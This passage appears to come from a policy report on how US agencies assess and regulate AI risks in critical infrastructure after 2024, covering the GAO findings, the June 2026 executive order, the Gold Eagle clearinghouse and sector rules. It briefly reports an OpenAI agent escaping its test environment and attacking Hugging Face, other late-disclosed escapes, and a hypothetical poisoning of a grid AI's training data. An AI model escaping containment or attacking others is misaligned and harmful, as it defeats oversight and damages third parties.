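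Officials gave GAO three explanations. They said 90 days was too short. Most agencies also said that uses of AI were changing quickly and that they lacked data on uses and risks. Finally, most had followed DHS's guidance and template, which did not cover likelihood, the level of risk or how to match remedies to risks.

CISA had already begun to fix the template. A revised version in August 2024 asked agencies to describe consequences, including effects on other sectors, and to match remedies to specific uses of AI. It also introduced percentages or rankings. GAO found that the revision closed most of the gaps but did not fully cover likelihood or the level of risk. In November 2024, DHS published a framework on who should do what about AI in infrastructure. CISA officials told GAO that it addressed impact but not likelihood.

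GAO's only recommendation was that DHS quickly complete the guidance and template and share them with every lead agency. DHS agreed, and in a letter of 2 December 2024 it promised a method for scoring consequence and likelihood, and advice on judging how widely a sector had adopted AI and how much control people kept over it. These additions could have made the estimates much better, since a dosing model that only advises, for example, is less dangerous than one that acts alone. But the agencies' second assessments were due at the end of January 2025, and DHS expected to finish the guidance and template by 31 March.

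### The guidelines for operators

DHS published its guidelines on 26 April 2024. According to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*, CISA led the work and based the guidelines partly on its own analysis of the January assessments.

The lead agencies had reported more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, which DHS sorted into ten groups. The largest groups were understanding operations better and improving performance, with 22 uses each, followed by automating routine operations with 21. Physical security had only five. The agencies said their sectors mainly used AI for work that was already partly automated, and they expected it to take on more complex work later. The figures count kinds of use and don't show how many facilities had adopted each one.

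For operators, DHS set out four steps, which ADMIN Magazine's *DHS Releases New Guidelines for Securing Critical Infrastructure* (2024) lists as govern, map, measure and manage. A water utility with a dosing model might apply them as follows:

1. Govern: make a named manager responsible for the model.
2. Map: record which equipment the model affects and what would happen if it were wrong.
3. Measure: compare its chlorine estimates with hand-tested samples every week.
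4. Manage: return to manual dosing if the gap passes a set limit.

The third step in DHS's guidelines called for repeatable methods and measurable metrics, SecurityWeek reported. DHS was asking operators to measure AI risks three months after the government's own agencies had failed to do so. The advice was still reasonable, because a utility can measure one model's errors much more easily than EPA can estimate the risk to a whole sector. Weekly comparisons from a few hundred utilities would also give EPA a basis for an estimate. But the guidelines were voluntary, and a utility could follow all four steps without telling EPA what it had learned.

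### What operators said they needed

In June 2024 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) held a workshop with federal officials, researchers, companies and people from five sectors: communications, information technology, water, energy and financial services. *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI* (Crichton, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports the discussion. Microsoft, which paid for the workshop and employed one of the co-authors, could benefit from the report's recommendation to help small operators adopt AI. The report's account of operators' difficulties less obviously serves a supplier's interest.

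Participants already had general advice from international standards and NIST's separate frameworks for AI, cybersecurity and privacy, but they struggled to work out which recommendations applied to them or which to follow first. Small operators could not afford to do everything, so they wanted guidance tailored to their sector and help setting priorities. A sector assessment that ranked risks could have given them a starting point, but it could not have supplied the money, data and trained staff they also needed.

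Some of their other difficulties help explain why likelihoods were hard to find. One participant described AI risk as a "hot potato" that senior executives passed to one another. If no executive is responsible for the risk, an agency that asks a company how often its models fail may find that nobody there is assigned to track it. Many operators were used to rules that a company either meets or breaks, whereas a model gives the right answer only with some probability. Operators also had no established channel for reporting AI failures unrelated to cybersecurity. Participants agreed that sharing such reports would be useful but disagreed about whether reporting should be compulsory.

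Before the workshop, Crichton and colleagues had also examined public federal reports on AI in finance, energy and water. The Department of Energy's summary of its assessment discussed AI that could help control energy infrastructure, but did not specify whether this meant generative AI or older kinds of model. For many of the uses the researchers found, the sources omitted basic details, such as whether an organisation relied on the system in daily work or was only testing it in a laboratory. EPA's material was outdated and sparse. The researchers also could not tell how many organisations in the three sectors used AI.

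To estimate how often dosing models will fail across the water sector, EPA would need to know roughly how many utilities have one, how many of those models act without approval, and how often such models have failed before. In 2024 it probably had none of these numbers.

### Why none of the assessments ranked the risks

Haste explains less about the gaps in the assessments than officials suggested. Ninety days was short enough that agencies could be expected to leave things out, but a lack of time alone would probably have left different gaps in different assessments. Every agency described uses of AI and almost every one listed remedies, but none evaluated the level of risk. The template CISA wrote in August 2024, months after the deadline, still did not fully cover likelihood, which is further evidence against haste as the main cause.

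Poor guidance fits the pattern much better. The three activities that DHS's first template left out were the three on which no assessment earned full marks. CISA wrote nine of the 17 assessments, so they are not all independent evidence, but the eight from other agencies had the same gaps. CISA also failed to provide guidance on tasks outside AI, which did not have the AI order's 90-day deadline. In 2025 GAO reported that CISA had lacked guidance for lead agencies on updating their general sector plans. The following year, GAO's *DHS Priority Recommendations* noted that CISA had not issued guidance on how those agencies should work with others to reduce risks to operational technology.

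Agencies could still do more than the template asked. One assessment included likelihood, and seven made some attempt to match remedies to risks. NIST had already covered the missing steps in a general guide to risk assessment published in 2012. CISA may have left likelihood out because it knew that agencies had little to base an estimate on. Its officials told GAO that they had concentrated on identifying uses of AI and their risks, and that historical data was limited and might remain so.

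The second round would have been a fair test of whether the guidance or a lack of data was the deeper problem, since agencies would have had a year's experience and a template that allowed for percentages or rankings. Usable rankings, even rough ones, would have pointed to the guidance, while empty boxes or very wide ranges would have pointed to a lack of data. Without that round, the best reading is that the guidance explains why agencies did not try to estimate the level of risk, and that a lack of data would probably have made their first estimates poor. Even poor estimates would have been an improvement, because engineers could have challenged them.

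Assessing risk by sector could also lead an agency to miss a danger that lay mostly outside its sector. GAO's scores could not reveal such an omission because GAO checked what was in each assessment, so the agency could still have earned full marks on all six activities.

Suppose one supplier serves five sectors, and each year there is a 1 percent chance that it sends out a faulty update that costs each sector $20 million. Each lead agency would calculate an average loss of $200,000 a year and might reasonably give the supplier a low priority. The five averages correctly add up to $1 million a year, but the separate assessments don't show that the losses would arrive together. The country should expect a $100 million loss about once a century, whereas five independent failures, each with the same 1 percent chance, would all happen in the same year only about once in ten billion years.

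Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that such overlap is already common. His group asked security chiefs in defence, finance, health care, energy and information technology about the gaps AI was creating, and reports that "the same models, providers, and deployment patterns appear in all five sectors". He concludes that handling a shared problem through five regulatory regimes adds cost but not security. Companies have an interest in that conclusion, but the observation about shared suppliers comes from people who run these systems and does not depend on his argument about regulation.

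The sector method gave the agencies good access to industry. Of the 18 sector coordinating councils that answered GAO's questionnaire, 17 said their lead agency had asked for their views on AI risk. In *Telecom sector leader sees strong collaboration in CISA work*, Mitchell (2024) reports that Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a telecommunications trade association, praised CISA's openness and credited years of earlier partnership. An agency without such relationships would have had trouble learning much in 90 days.

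President Biden had also anticipated that sectors would share risks, so he had the agencies coordinate with CISA, which produced a cross-sector analysis. But the assessments CISA worked from gave almost no likelihoods and, judging by the public reports, often didn't specify the type of model. So although CISA could identify uses that many sectors had in common, it would have struggled to say which shared system was the most dangerous.

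### After the order's revocation

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, days before the second assessments were due. This ended the instructions to assess AI risk every year and to make parts of the guidelines mandatory. The deadline for making them mandatory had passed less than a month earlier.

The revocation did not automatically cancel what agencies had done under the order. In a second order, which CustomsMobile reproduces, Trump told senior officials to review all those actions. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with his new AI policy, as appropriate and within the law, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The guidelines were never binding, so operators can keep using them whatever their official status.

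The AI Safety and Security Board, which DHS had set up under Biden's order, lasted only a little longer, until DHS closed it in March 2025. In November 2024 the outgoing Secretary of Homeland Security, Alejandro Mayorkas, had said of the board, "I certainly hope it persists", according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. He expected its 23 members to put the new framework into practice and encourage others to adopt it.

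GAO's recommendation remained open in July 2026. DHS had moved its target date to 31 March 2027, two years later than it first promised. According to GAO, DHS said agencies could not develop any sector risk assessments until the administration finished reviewing NSM-22. CISA would then take up the subject with the lead agencies again "as appropriate".

This pause is broader than the revocation required, because lead agencies still have a separate duty under section 665d to assess sector risk. Their obligation to follow presidential directives gives DHS some basis for waiting, but it is harder to see why the law would stop EPA from estimating how likely a dosing model is to fail.

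It is unclear whether any agency submitted a second assessment in January 2025. DHS had said in December that the agencies would complete them, and some drafts were presumably well advanced when Trump revoked the order, but there is no public record of a second round. DHS's account makes it very unlikely that a second round took place later, at least up to July 2026. The Internet Security Alliance's review covers some of the same issues for five sectors, not including water, but it is a private survey of cybersecurity gaps.

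## How federal policy has divided AI security work since 2024

Each lead agency studied AI in its own sector for the January 2024 assessments. Most federal measures since then have given the work to a central body that serves all sectors.

The choice between sector agencies and a central body resembles the one CISA faces between sector specialists and generalists. Agencies such as EPA and HHS know their sectors' equipment and operators, while a central body is more likely to notice that two sectors have bought the same AI model. A central body would also need only one team of AI specialists, who are scarce and expensive, instead of one at each agency. But it would have to get the attention of thousands of operators who are used to dealing with another agency.

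The better arrangement depends partly on the danger. A flaw in shared software is much the same in a bank as in a waterworks, and one patch will usually fix both, so a central body can handle it without knowing much about either business. The drift of a chlorine estimator, however, depends on local conditions. A central body could advise every utility to check for drift, but it would need EPA or the utility to determine how large an error is dangerous.

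### The 2024 framework of roles

DHS's November 2024 framework covered all 16 critical infrastructure sectors and divided AI security work according to what each organisation does with AI, regardless of sector.

| Who | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Cloud and computing providers | Vet their own suppliers, control access, guard data centres, watch for suspicious activity and give people a way to report it |
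| AI developers | Design for security from the start, test models for dangerous abilities and ways of failing, and support independent assessment of riskier models |
| Operators | Account for AI in their cybersecurity, protect customers' data, be open about their use of AI, monitor how models perform and share the results with developers |
| Governments | Use AI responsibly in public services, support safety research and advance standards, including through law and regulation |

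DHS also gave universities and public interest groups a part in research and standards.

Under this approach, the developer of the drifting chlorine estimator would test for such failures beforehand, and the utility would detect them in service and report them to the developer. This division makes sense because the developer cannot monitor the town's water and the utility probably cannot retrain the model. It also comes closer than most federal policy to assigning responsibility for preventing an AI failure.

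The framework was voluntary, however, so a developer could skip the tests without breaking any rule. Four months later, DHS closed the board that was supposed to promote the framework.

### The proposed AI information-sharing center

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC, to share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors. DHS would lead it, working with the Office of the National Cyber Director and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most existing ISACs serve a single industry. If criminals found a way to make a particular language model reveal passwords, WaterISAC could warn water utilities, but a hospital using the same model would need someone to pass the warning on. An AI-ISAC could warn the utilities, the hospital and the model's maker at the same time.

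Progress on the AI information-sharing center has been slow. In February 2026 Nick Andersen, then CISA's executive assistant director for cybersecurity, described an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would finish, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported him saying that a draft memo on setting up the center was circulating among agencies, with a couple of options still open. Andersen wanted to get the design right so that industry would not later create "a separate, parallel group". There is no sign that the center had opened by early December 2026.

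The plan limits the center to security threats, so a utility whose forecasts fail in a heatwave may have no more reason to report the failure to the center than to WaterISAC.

### NIST's planned profile

NIST's project deals more directly with the AI in a plant. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) announced in April that the institute would write a "profile" for critical infrastructure, a version of its general AI Risk Management Framework adapted to that setting. The profile would cover operational technology as well as office systems. An operator would use it to work out what it needs from an AI system and to state those needs in terms that its engineers, the developer and other suppliers can act on.

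Many of the needs on NIST's list concern failures that can happen without an attacker. Sheh and Stanley want the profile to address predictable behaviour, fail-safe operation and "graceful degradation", where a failing system loses function gradually and alerts its supervisors. They give the example of monitoring a plant for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". For the town's demand forecast, the supplier might state the temperature range in which it tested the model. On a hotter day, the software would warn the operator and return the pump to its ordinary level limits.

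That check would catch the heatwave but could easily miss the drifting chlorine estimator. Flow and temperature can stay within their usual ranges while their relationship to chlorine changes, for example because the utility has started using a different water source. The utility would still need an independent sensor or a hand-tested sample to detect the drift.

NIST's central approach has both strengths and limits. Common definitions would spare a supplier from answering the same question in 16 different forms. NIST can also recommend that a utility set a maximum error for its estimator, but choosing the right figure requires knowledge of chemistry and public health, which are EPA's field. Sheh and Stanley invited operators, regulators and others to contribute, so some of that knowledge may reach the profile. They also recognise that plants have old equipment and limited money. No draft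 of the profile appears to have followed by early December.

### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after AI had become much better at finding ways into computers. About six weeks earlier, several chief executives of large banks had met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the chair of the Federal Reserve and executives of the AI company Anthropic at the White House. American Banker's *Trump's AI order gives small banks access to new AI models* reports that they discussed Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could find software flaws faster than human experts. Attackers might use such a model to exploit flaws before banks could patch them.

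The order's text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), assigns the following work.

| Section | Task | Who leads | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2(a) and 2(b) | Give priority to defending national security and military computer systems | Committee on National Security Systems; Department of Defense | 30 days |
| 2(c) | Issue directives for civilian agencies' systems, expand AI defence tools and help small operators get them | DHS, through CISA | 30 days |
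| 2(d) | Form a clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury, consulting the National Cyber Director, NSA and CISA | 30 days |
| 2(e) | Look for grant money for AI that detects flaws | Office of Management and Budget | 30 days |
| 2(f) | Widen the hiring of cybersecurity specialists | Office of Personnel Management | 60 days |
| 3(a) | Test how well AI models can hack | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 60 days |
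| 3(b) | Design a voluntary scheme for early government access to models | Treasury, NSA and CISA | 60 days |
| 4 | Give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers | Attorney General | None |

The order mostly centralizes this work. Treasury is the lead agency for banks, but section 2(d) gives it a task that covers every sector. The order mentions rural hospitals and local utilities as operators that need help, yet it does not name HHS, EPA or the Department of Energy. Section 3 provides for coordination with other agencies "as appropriate", so these three could take part in the work on AI models, but it gives them no specific task.

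#### Early access to frontier models

Section 3 concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Under section 3(a), the agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered". Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can help the government select those partners. A bank or power company selected as a partner could use the model to search its own software for flaws before most attackers had a comparable model.

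An earlier draft of the order asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The shorter period is easier on developers and may also help defenders. The government gets the model before the trusted partners do, so a 90-day review could delay a power company's access by three months.

Section 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the scheme could miss risks if big developers decline to join, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly or if the review is too short. It also notes that the administration took a much firmer approach when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities.

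Even with full participation, the tests would reveal little about most of the AI that plants run, because they measure what a model could do to other people's computers. A small model that estimates chlorine cannot hack anything, so NSA would have no reason to examine it, even if its estimates were poor.

#### Tools for small operators

Section 2(c) instructs CISA to help states, local authorities and operators such as "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities" get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. American Banker called this welcome news for community banks.

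A small water utility might have one person looking after its computers. With a good model, she could probably check every machine's settings in an afternoon and find the accounts that still have factory passwords. She would still have to confirm the findings and fix the problems without stopping the pumps. If the model scanned the control network directly, the scan might interrupt an old controller, a danger that CISA and its partners described in their guide to zero trust. The utility would therefore also have to manage the risks of using AI for defense.

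The order provides no new money and relies on funds that Congress has already approved, so the Congressional Research Service found it unclear how agencies would pay for the expanded tools and services.

Companies may also find voluntary tools hard to refuse. *Cyber Strategy at the AI Frontier*, the law firm Sidley's commentary on the order, suggests that AI defence tools could become a baseline expectation, and warns that companies may have signed contracts and taken on obligations without anticipating this.

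### The clearinghouse since July

The administration announced the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, on 14 July, twelve days after the order's deadline for forming it. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that it was already operating within Treasury. According to the White House (2026), it had begun collecting reports of flaws from various industries, ranking them and coordinating checks.

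Such a body is needed because of the volume of reports. Suppose that AI tools produce 600 reports in a week about software that utilities use. Gold Eagle first removes duplicates, which might leave 400. Its staff then check whether each flaw is real, and perhaps 150 are. They rank those and send them to the software's makers, who write patches for operators to install. Without the clearinghouse, each maker might receive the same report from five companies and spend its time answering duplicates.

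These figures are invented for illustration. The clearinghouse can rank the 150 flaws by how easily an intruder could exploit them, but it is less likely to know that the flaw ranked ninetieth is in the controller that sets a town's chlorine dose, while the one ranked third is in a program that prints bills. The utility knows this, and EPA could find out which products are common in waterworks.

At launch, the administration had not specified who would run the clearinghouse day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). SC Media also noted that Gold Eagle mainly coordinates repairs and does not order companies to make them.

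*AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, describes Treasury, CISA and the Department of Defense as joint managers of Gold Eagle. Gold Eagle passes confirmed flaws to software makers through VINCE, a platform at Carnegie Mellon University that CISA already used for this purpose. People who find flaws by traditional means should keep reporting them through VINCE, and operators should report attacks in progress through the usual incident channels. So although the clearinghouse is based in Treasury, it depends heavily on CISA, which has lost about a third of its staff.

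It also depends on companies being willing to share. Wiley advises them to check whether the 2015 information-sharing law protects what they submit, and to look for protection in Gold Eagle's terms if the law lapses or does not clearly apply.

The government does not appear to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed, how many patches have followed or how many operators have installed them. Experts interviewed in August thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help deciding what to fix first, according to Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*. CISA has put more weight on setting priorities. Andersen, by then its acting director, called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference that month, and a CISA directive following the order encouraged civilian agencies to concentrate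 on flaws that attackers could actually exploit.

Gold Eagle is one of several such efforts. In August, California announced a programme to find flaws and help with incidents in state systems and critical infrastructure. Private groups such as the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, are also using AI to search for flaws. These efforts should find more flaws, but they will also send more reports to makers and operators who are already struggling to keep up.

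### The autumn attacks and the White House task force

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks using automated AI tools, according to CyberScoop. The agency considered the attacks faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind, and thought good ordinary security would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. On 5 December the FBI warned that campaigns using such tools were aimed at critical infrastructure worldwide.

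Patches and better passwords help protect a utility against AI-assisted attacks whether or not it owns any AI, but they don't keep a chlorine estimator from drifting. Officials often discuss "AI security" as one subject, so an operator could follow all the advice on AI-assisted attacks and still not check its own models.

On 4 October President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new AI task force. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). None of the members named in that report comes from CISA, EPA, HHS or the Department of Energy. Trump said the group would consult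 infrastructure operators, among others.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that should end around 12 February 2027. At the same meeting, it commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). A faulty dosing model could come under infrastructure protection or accountability, but it might be covered by neither if the advisers treat infrastructure mainly as a target for hackers.

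CISA has had no visible part in the White House AI task force. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, noted its absence the day after Clayton's appointment. A month later, in *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously missing*, Geller (2026) reported that experts said the group could have trouble working with operators without the agency. CISA may be helping in private. But its director approves the members of the ANCHOR-CI councils, so a task force that wants candid advice from operators would probably do better to include CISA.

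#### Reporting without legal penalty

On 12 November the task force discussed how to get operators to report attacks and security flaws "without fear of legal consequences", according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). This could mean that no regulator would use a report against the operator that sent it, which would remove a reason to stay silent. It could also mean excusing the operator from paying for the damage, which would leave the cost to the people harmed. Reuters does not say which of these the task force has in mind.

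The same meeting covered national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents. Over the summer, an OpenAI agent had broken out of its test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI and other companies then disclosed further escapes, often weeks or months after they happened. For infrastructure, a reporting standard for developers could be more useful than one for operators if "safety incidents" included bad AI advice to a plant. A developer hears from many customers, so it could recognise a common fault that each utility had thought was an isolated problem.

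#### The November infrastructure effort

On 25 November, the White House announced a "whole-of-government effort" to protect critical infrastructure. Its stated aims include modernising federal computer systems. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Arcand, 2026), published the same day, describes a broader push based on new staff, new initiatives and changes of leadership. The article's subjects include hiring at CISA and an FBI campaign called Operation Winter SHIELD.

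Hiring more staff at CISA would help Gold Eagle and almost every other measure described here. Modernising federal systems would mainly protect the government's own work, though operators would benefit indirectly if agencies could analyse their reports faster. Neither step would involve checking the models that run in privately owned plants.

### The administration's case and its critics

The administration argues that voluntary work with industry is faster than regulation and less likely to hold back useful technology. In his order, Trump promises not to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and the White House says agencies and companies built Gold Eagle using existing federal powers and money.

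The evidence favors the administration on speed. Gold Eagle opened six weeks after the order, whereas CISA was still working in July 2026 on an incident reporting rule that Congress had requested in 2022. When attackers can exploit a flaw within days, a clearinghouse that is already open is more useful than a better one that might open in 2030. Centralizing the work also keeps several agencies from scanning the same software.

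Critics doubt that the central bodies can do the job. In Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), an industry source said that CISA's employees no longer seemed free to work with companies or coordinate with other agencies as they once had. Others said the agency had played a secondary role in the response to Mythos. These sources were anonymous, but CISA's later absence from the task force fits their account. *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) reported in late November that the government's senior cybersecurity officials were changing just as AI threats grew. In June, Andersen insisted that CISA was ready for a leading role under the order, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The order formally gave CISA that role, and published results from Gold Eagle would be the simplest way to show that he was right.

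The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting model details and unrepaired flaws in one clearinghouse would attract attackers. It adds that Treasury did not specifically ask for money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget request.

In October, Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell and Republican Senator Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate federal safety standards and independent testing for AI (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). They wanted agencies to test models more rigorously, including for attempts to escape from test environments. Compulsory tests would cover developers who stay out of the voluntary scheme. But tests of a general model before release cannot show how it will behave once a supplier has connected it to a particular plant, so they would not replace checks by the operator or its regulator.

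The most serious weakness for infrastructure is that little of the recent work concerns AI failures. The Congressional Research Service sees an apparent shift since President Biden's order from AI safety to AI security, or protection from outside threats such as cyberattacks. The shift is understandable in a year of AI-assisted attacks, and Treasury's central clearinghouse is a reasonable response to them. However, the lead agencies' AI risk assessments remain on hold, and no central body has clearly taken them over. The shift does not explain the hold, since the assessments would hardly compete with the clearinghouse for staff.

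## What agencies can require of AI in electricity, water, health care and finance

The lead agencies' AI risk assessments are on hold, so each sector's existing laws determine whether operators have to check their AI. A bank examiner can ask to see how a bank tests its models, but EPA has no rule requiring a wastewater plant even to assess its cybersecurity.

### Electricity

The Department of Energy leads the sector but does not write the rules for control rooms. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit, drafts reliability standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to draft a standard on a particular subject but cannot write one itself. NERC and six regional organisations audit the companies and can fine them.

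Congress created this system in 2005 after a blackout that involved no attacker. On 14 August 2003, alarm software in an Ohio utility's control room stopped working, and the operators did not notice. Power lines were sagging into overgrown trees and shutting off one after another, and the operators understood the problem too late to contain it. About 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time.

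NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards set the security rules for the grid's computers. According to a February 2026 post on Energy Central, NERC drafted almost all of them before generative AI became important, so they neither permit nor forbid it. A utility has to treat an AI system like any other software. If the utility finds that losing or misusing the system could harm the grid within 15 minutes, the CIP standards apply. The utility then ranks the system as low, medium or high impact based on the damage it could do, and the standards are stricter for higher-impact systems.

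A program that adjusts voltage automatically would probably meet the 15-minute test, while one that predicts which transformers will fail next month would not. Genie, the California grid operator's outage assistant, is harder to classify because it only summarises reports, but an operator might act on a wrong summary within minutes. A tool's location also matters, because software on the same protected network as the control systems comes under many of the same rules even if it only gives advice.

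A utility has to control who can use a covered system, track its security patches and approve changes to its configuration. The last of these duties comes from standard CIP-010, and *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a September 2026 post by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes a gap in it. Suppose a utility approves an alarm-ranking tool in March, and in June the supplier replaces the model on its own servers. The program in the control room keeps the same version number and network connection, so it still matches the utility's records. But it may now rank alarms differently from the tool that engineers tested, and nobody at the utility has approved the change.

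Much equipment also falls outside the stricter rules. In its *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026), a review of whether the CIP standards are keeping up, NERC found that most of the operational technology running the grid is now outside the medium- and high-impact categories. FERC approved a revised standard for low-impact systems in March 2026, in a rule published on GovInfo, but NERC expected many basic protections to remain optional for those systems. The law also excludes local distribution, the lines that bring power to homes, so Entergy Louisiana's system for rerouting power automatically is probably mainly a matter for state regulators, like the utilities' AI that New York is auditing.

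The CIP standards deal with security, so a demand forecast that fails in a heatwave does not breach them. NERC's separate operating standards are more useful here, and they make no exception for a company whose model was wrong. They require companies that run transmission lines to assess the state of the grid at least every 30 minutes, have a procedure for checking the quality of that assessment, and keep the grid within safe limits.

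NERC has written little about AI in control rooms. For the roadmap, it asked the industry to rank 34 security risks, including an attack on AI tools. In its example, someone tampers with the training data of a system that manages voltage, and the system then destabilises several transformers until customers lose power. NERC's final recommendations cover passwords, encryption, cloud services and other subjects, but none is specifically about AI. Schlottmann's *Integrating AI into Compliance Programs* reports that NERC, in comments to the Department of Energy, supported using AI in grid operations and promised to monitor the risks.

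FERC has moved much faster on the electricity that AI consumes than on AI that helps run the grid. In July 2026 it ordered NERC to file mandatory standards for data centers and similar users (Patel, 2026, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft standards covered computing facilities that draw at least 50 megawatts and connect at 100 kilovolts or more (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, four months after the order, though it had been studying these large users before then (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). Even so, FERC can advance a new standard quickly when it considers a danger urgent. There is no sign that it has issued a similar order about AI that helps run the grid.

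### Water

EPA is the risk management agency for the water sector and also regulates drinking water quality, with states doing most of the enforcement. It has much more power over the water a plant supplies than over the plant's computers.

Under the Safe Drinking Water Act, community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people must assess their risks from malicious acts and natural hazards every five years. The Congressional Research Service's *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents* (2026) explains that the assessment must cover automated systems and their security. The utility must also write an emergency plan and certify to EPA that it has completed both. A utility with an AI dosing system would have to include that system in its assessment. But model drift is neither a malicious act nor a natural hazard, so the utility could arguably leave the risk of drift out.

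In 2024 EPA reported that more than 70 percent of the water systems it had inspected since September 2023 were violating basic requirements of this section. EPA may have chosen systems it already suspected, so the national rate could be lower.

#### The withdrawn memorandum of 2023

State inspectors visit water systems, generally every three years, to check their equipment and operations. In March 2023 EPA tried to extend these inspections to the cybersecurity of operational technology by issuing a memorandum that interpreted existing rules as already requiring it. The idea was reasonable enough, since an inspector who checks a pump might be expected to check the controller that runs it.

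Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa, joined by two associations of water utilities, challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court. They argued that EPA had skipped the procedure for making a new rule and that the Safe Drinking Water Act did not let it expand the inspections in this way. The court suspended the memorandum in July, and EPA withdrew it in October.

The court never ruled on whether EPA had the power. If EPA now told inspectors to ask how a utility tests its dosing model, it would probably be sued on the same grounds. It could resolve the procedural complaint by consulting the public and issuing a full regulation, but that would take much longer, and a court might still decide that the act does not authorize the requirement.

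#### GAO's 2026 findings

In August 2024, GAO told EPA to assess the water sector's risks and to review whether its own legal powers were sufficient. Hinchman (2026), in *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that EPA had done both. EPA completed a general risk assessment and a plan in January 2025. In the legal review, it found that wastewater systems and small drinking water systems had no duty to assess their cybersecurity risks, and that federal water law significantly limited its ability to impose one.

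EPA's plan therefore depends on utilities volunteering and on help from CISA that may not be available. Hinchman noted that the 2027 budget request would reduce funding for CISA's work with operators and lead agencies by about 65 percent. At the same hearing, Representative Gabe Amo said EPA was understaffed for its role as lead agency, according to Water Online (2026). The plan's first version described success only in broad terms, without numbers, though EPA said it would look for measurable goals.

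EPA does not appear to have issued any rule on AI in water plants in 2025 or 2026.

#### The chlorine rule

EPA's best tool against the drifting chlorine estimator may be an old rule for plants that treat river or lake water. The disinfectant level in water entering the pipes must not stay below 0.2 milligrams per litre for more than four hours. A plant that serves more than 3,300 people must measure the level continuously by an approved method, so it could not rely on a model's estimate.

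In the earlier example, the true chlorine level falls to 0.2 in week 40, and the utility would break the rule soon afterwards. Staff who compared the required measurements with the model's estimates would notice the difference months earlier. The rule applies to the chlorine level, so EPA would not have to show that the model was badly designed or that anyone had tampered with it.

This protection is still crude. The legal minimum is only a fifth of this utility's target level. The federal upper limit is a yearly average, so a short overdose might not exceed it. No equivalent federal limit covers a pump schedule that lets a tank run dry.

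### Health care

HHS leads the health care sector, and its Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep an unsafe AI product off the market. FDA deals mainly with the company that makes a model, unlike NERC and EPA, which deal with the company that uses it.

FDA can generally regulate software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Before selling a program that looks for strokes in brain scans, for example, the maker normally has to show FDA that the program is as safe and effective as a similar product already on sale, or supply fuller evidence that it is safe and effective. FDA can also inspect the maker and order a recall.

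Congress has also addressed models that change after approval. Since 2022, a device maker has been able to submit a plan for future updates along with the device. The plan sets out what the maker may change, how it will test each change and what results are acceptable. Updates that follow the plan need no new review. A similar rule would close much of the gap in the electricity standards, where a supplier can replace a model without the utility's approval.

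Device makers must tell FDA if a product may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or if it malfunctioned in a way that could cause one. Hospitals must report deaths to FDA and serious injuries to the maker. These duties apply whether or not anyone attacked the device, so they cover AI failures. Water utilities have no comparable duty to report such failures. But reporting depends on someone recognising the cause. If a program misses a stroke, the doctor may think the scan was simply hard to read.

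#### What FDA does not review

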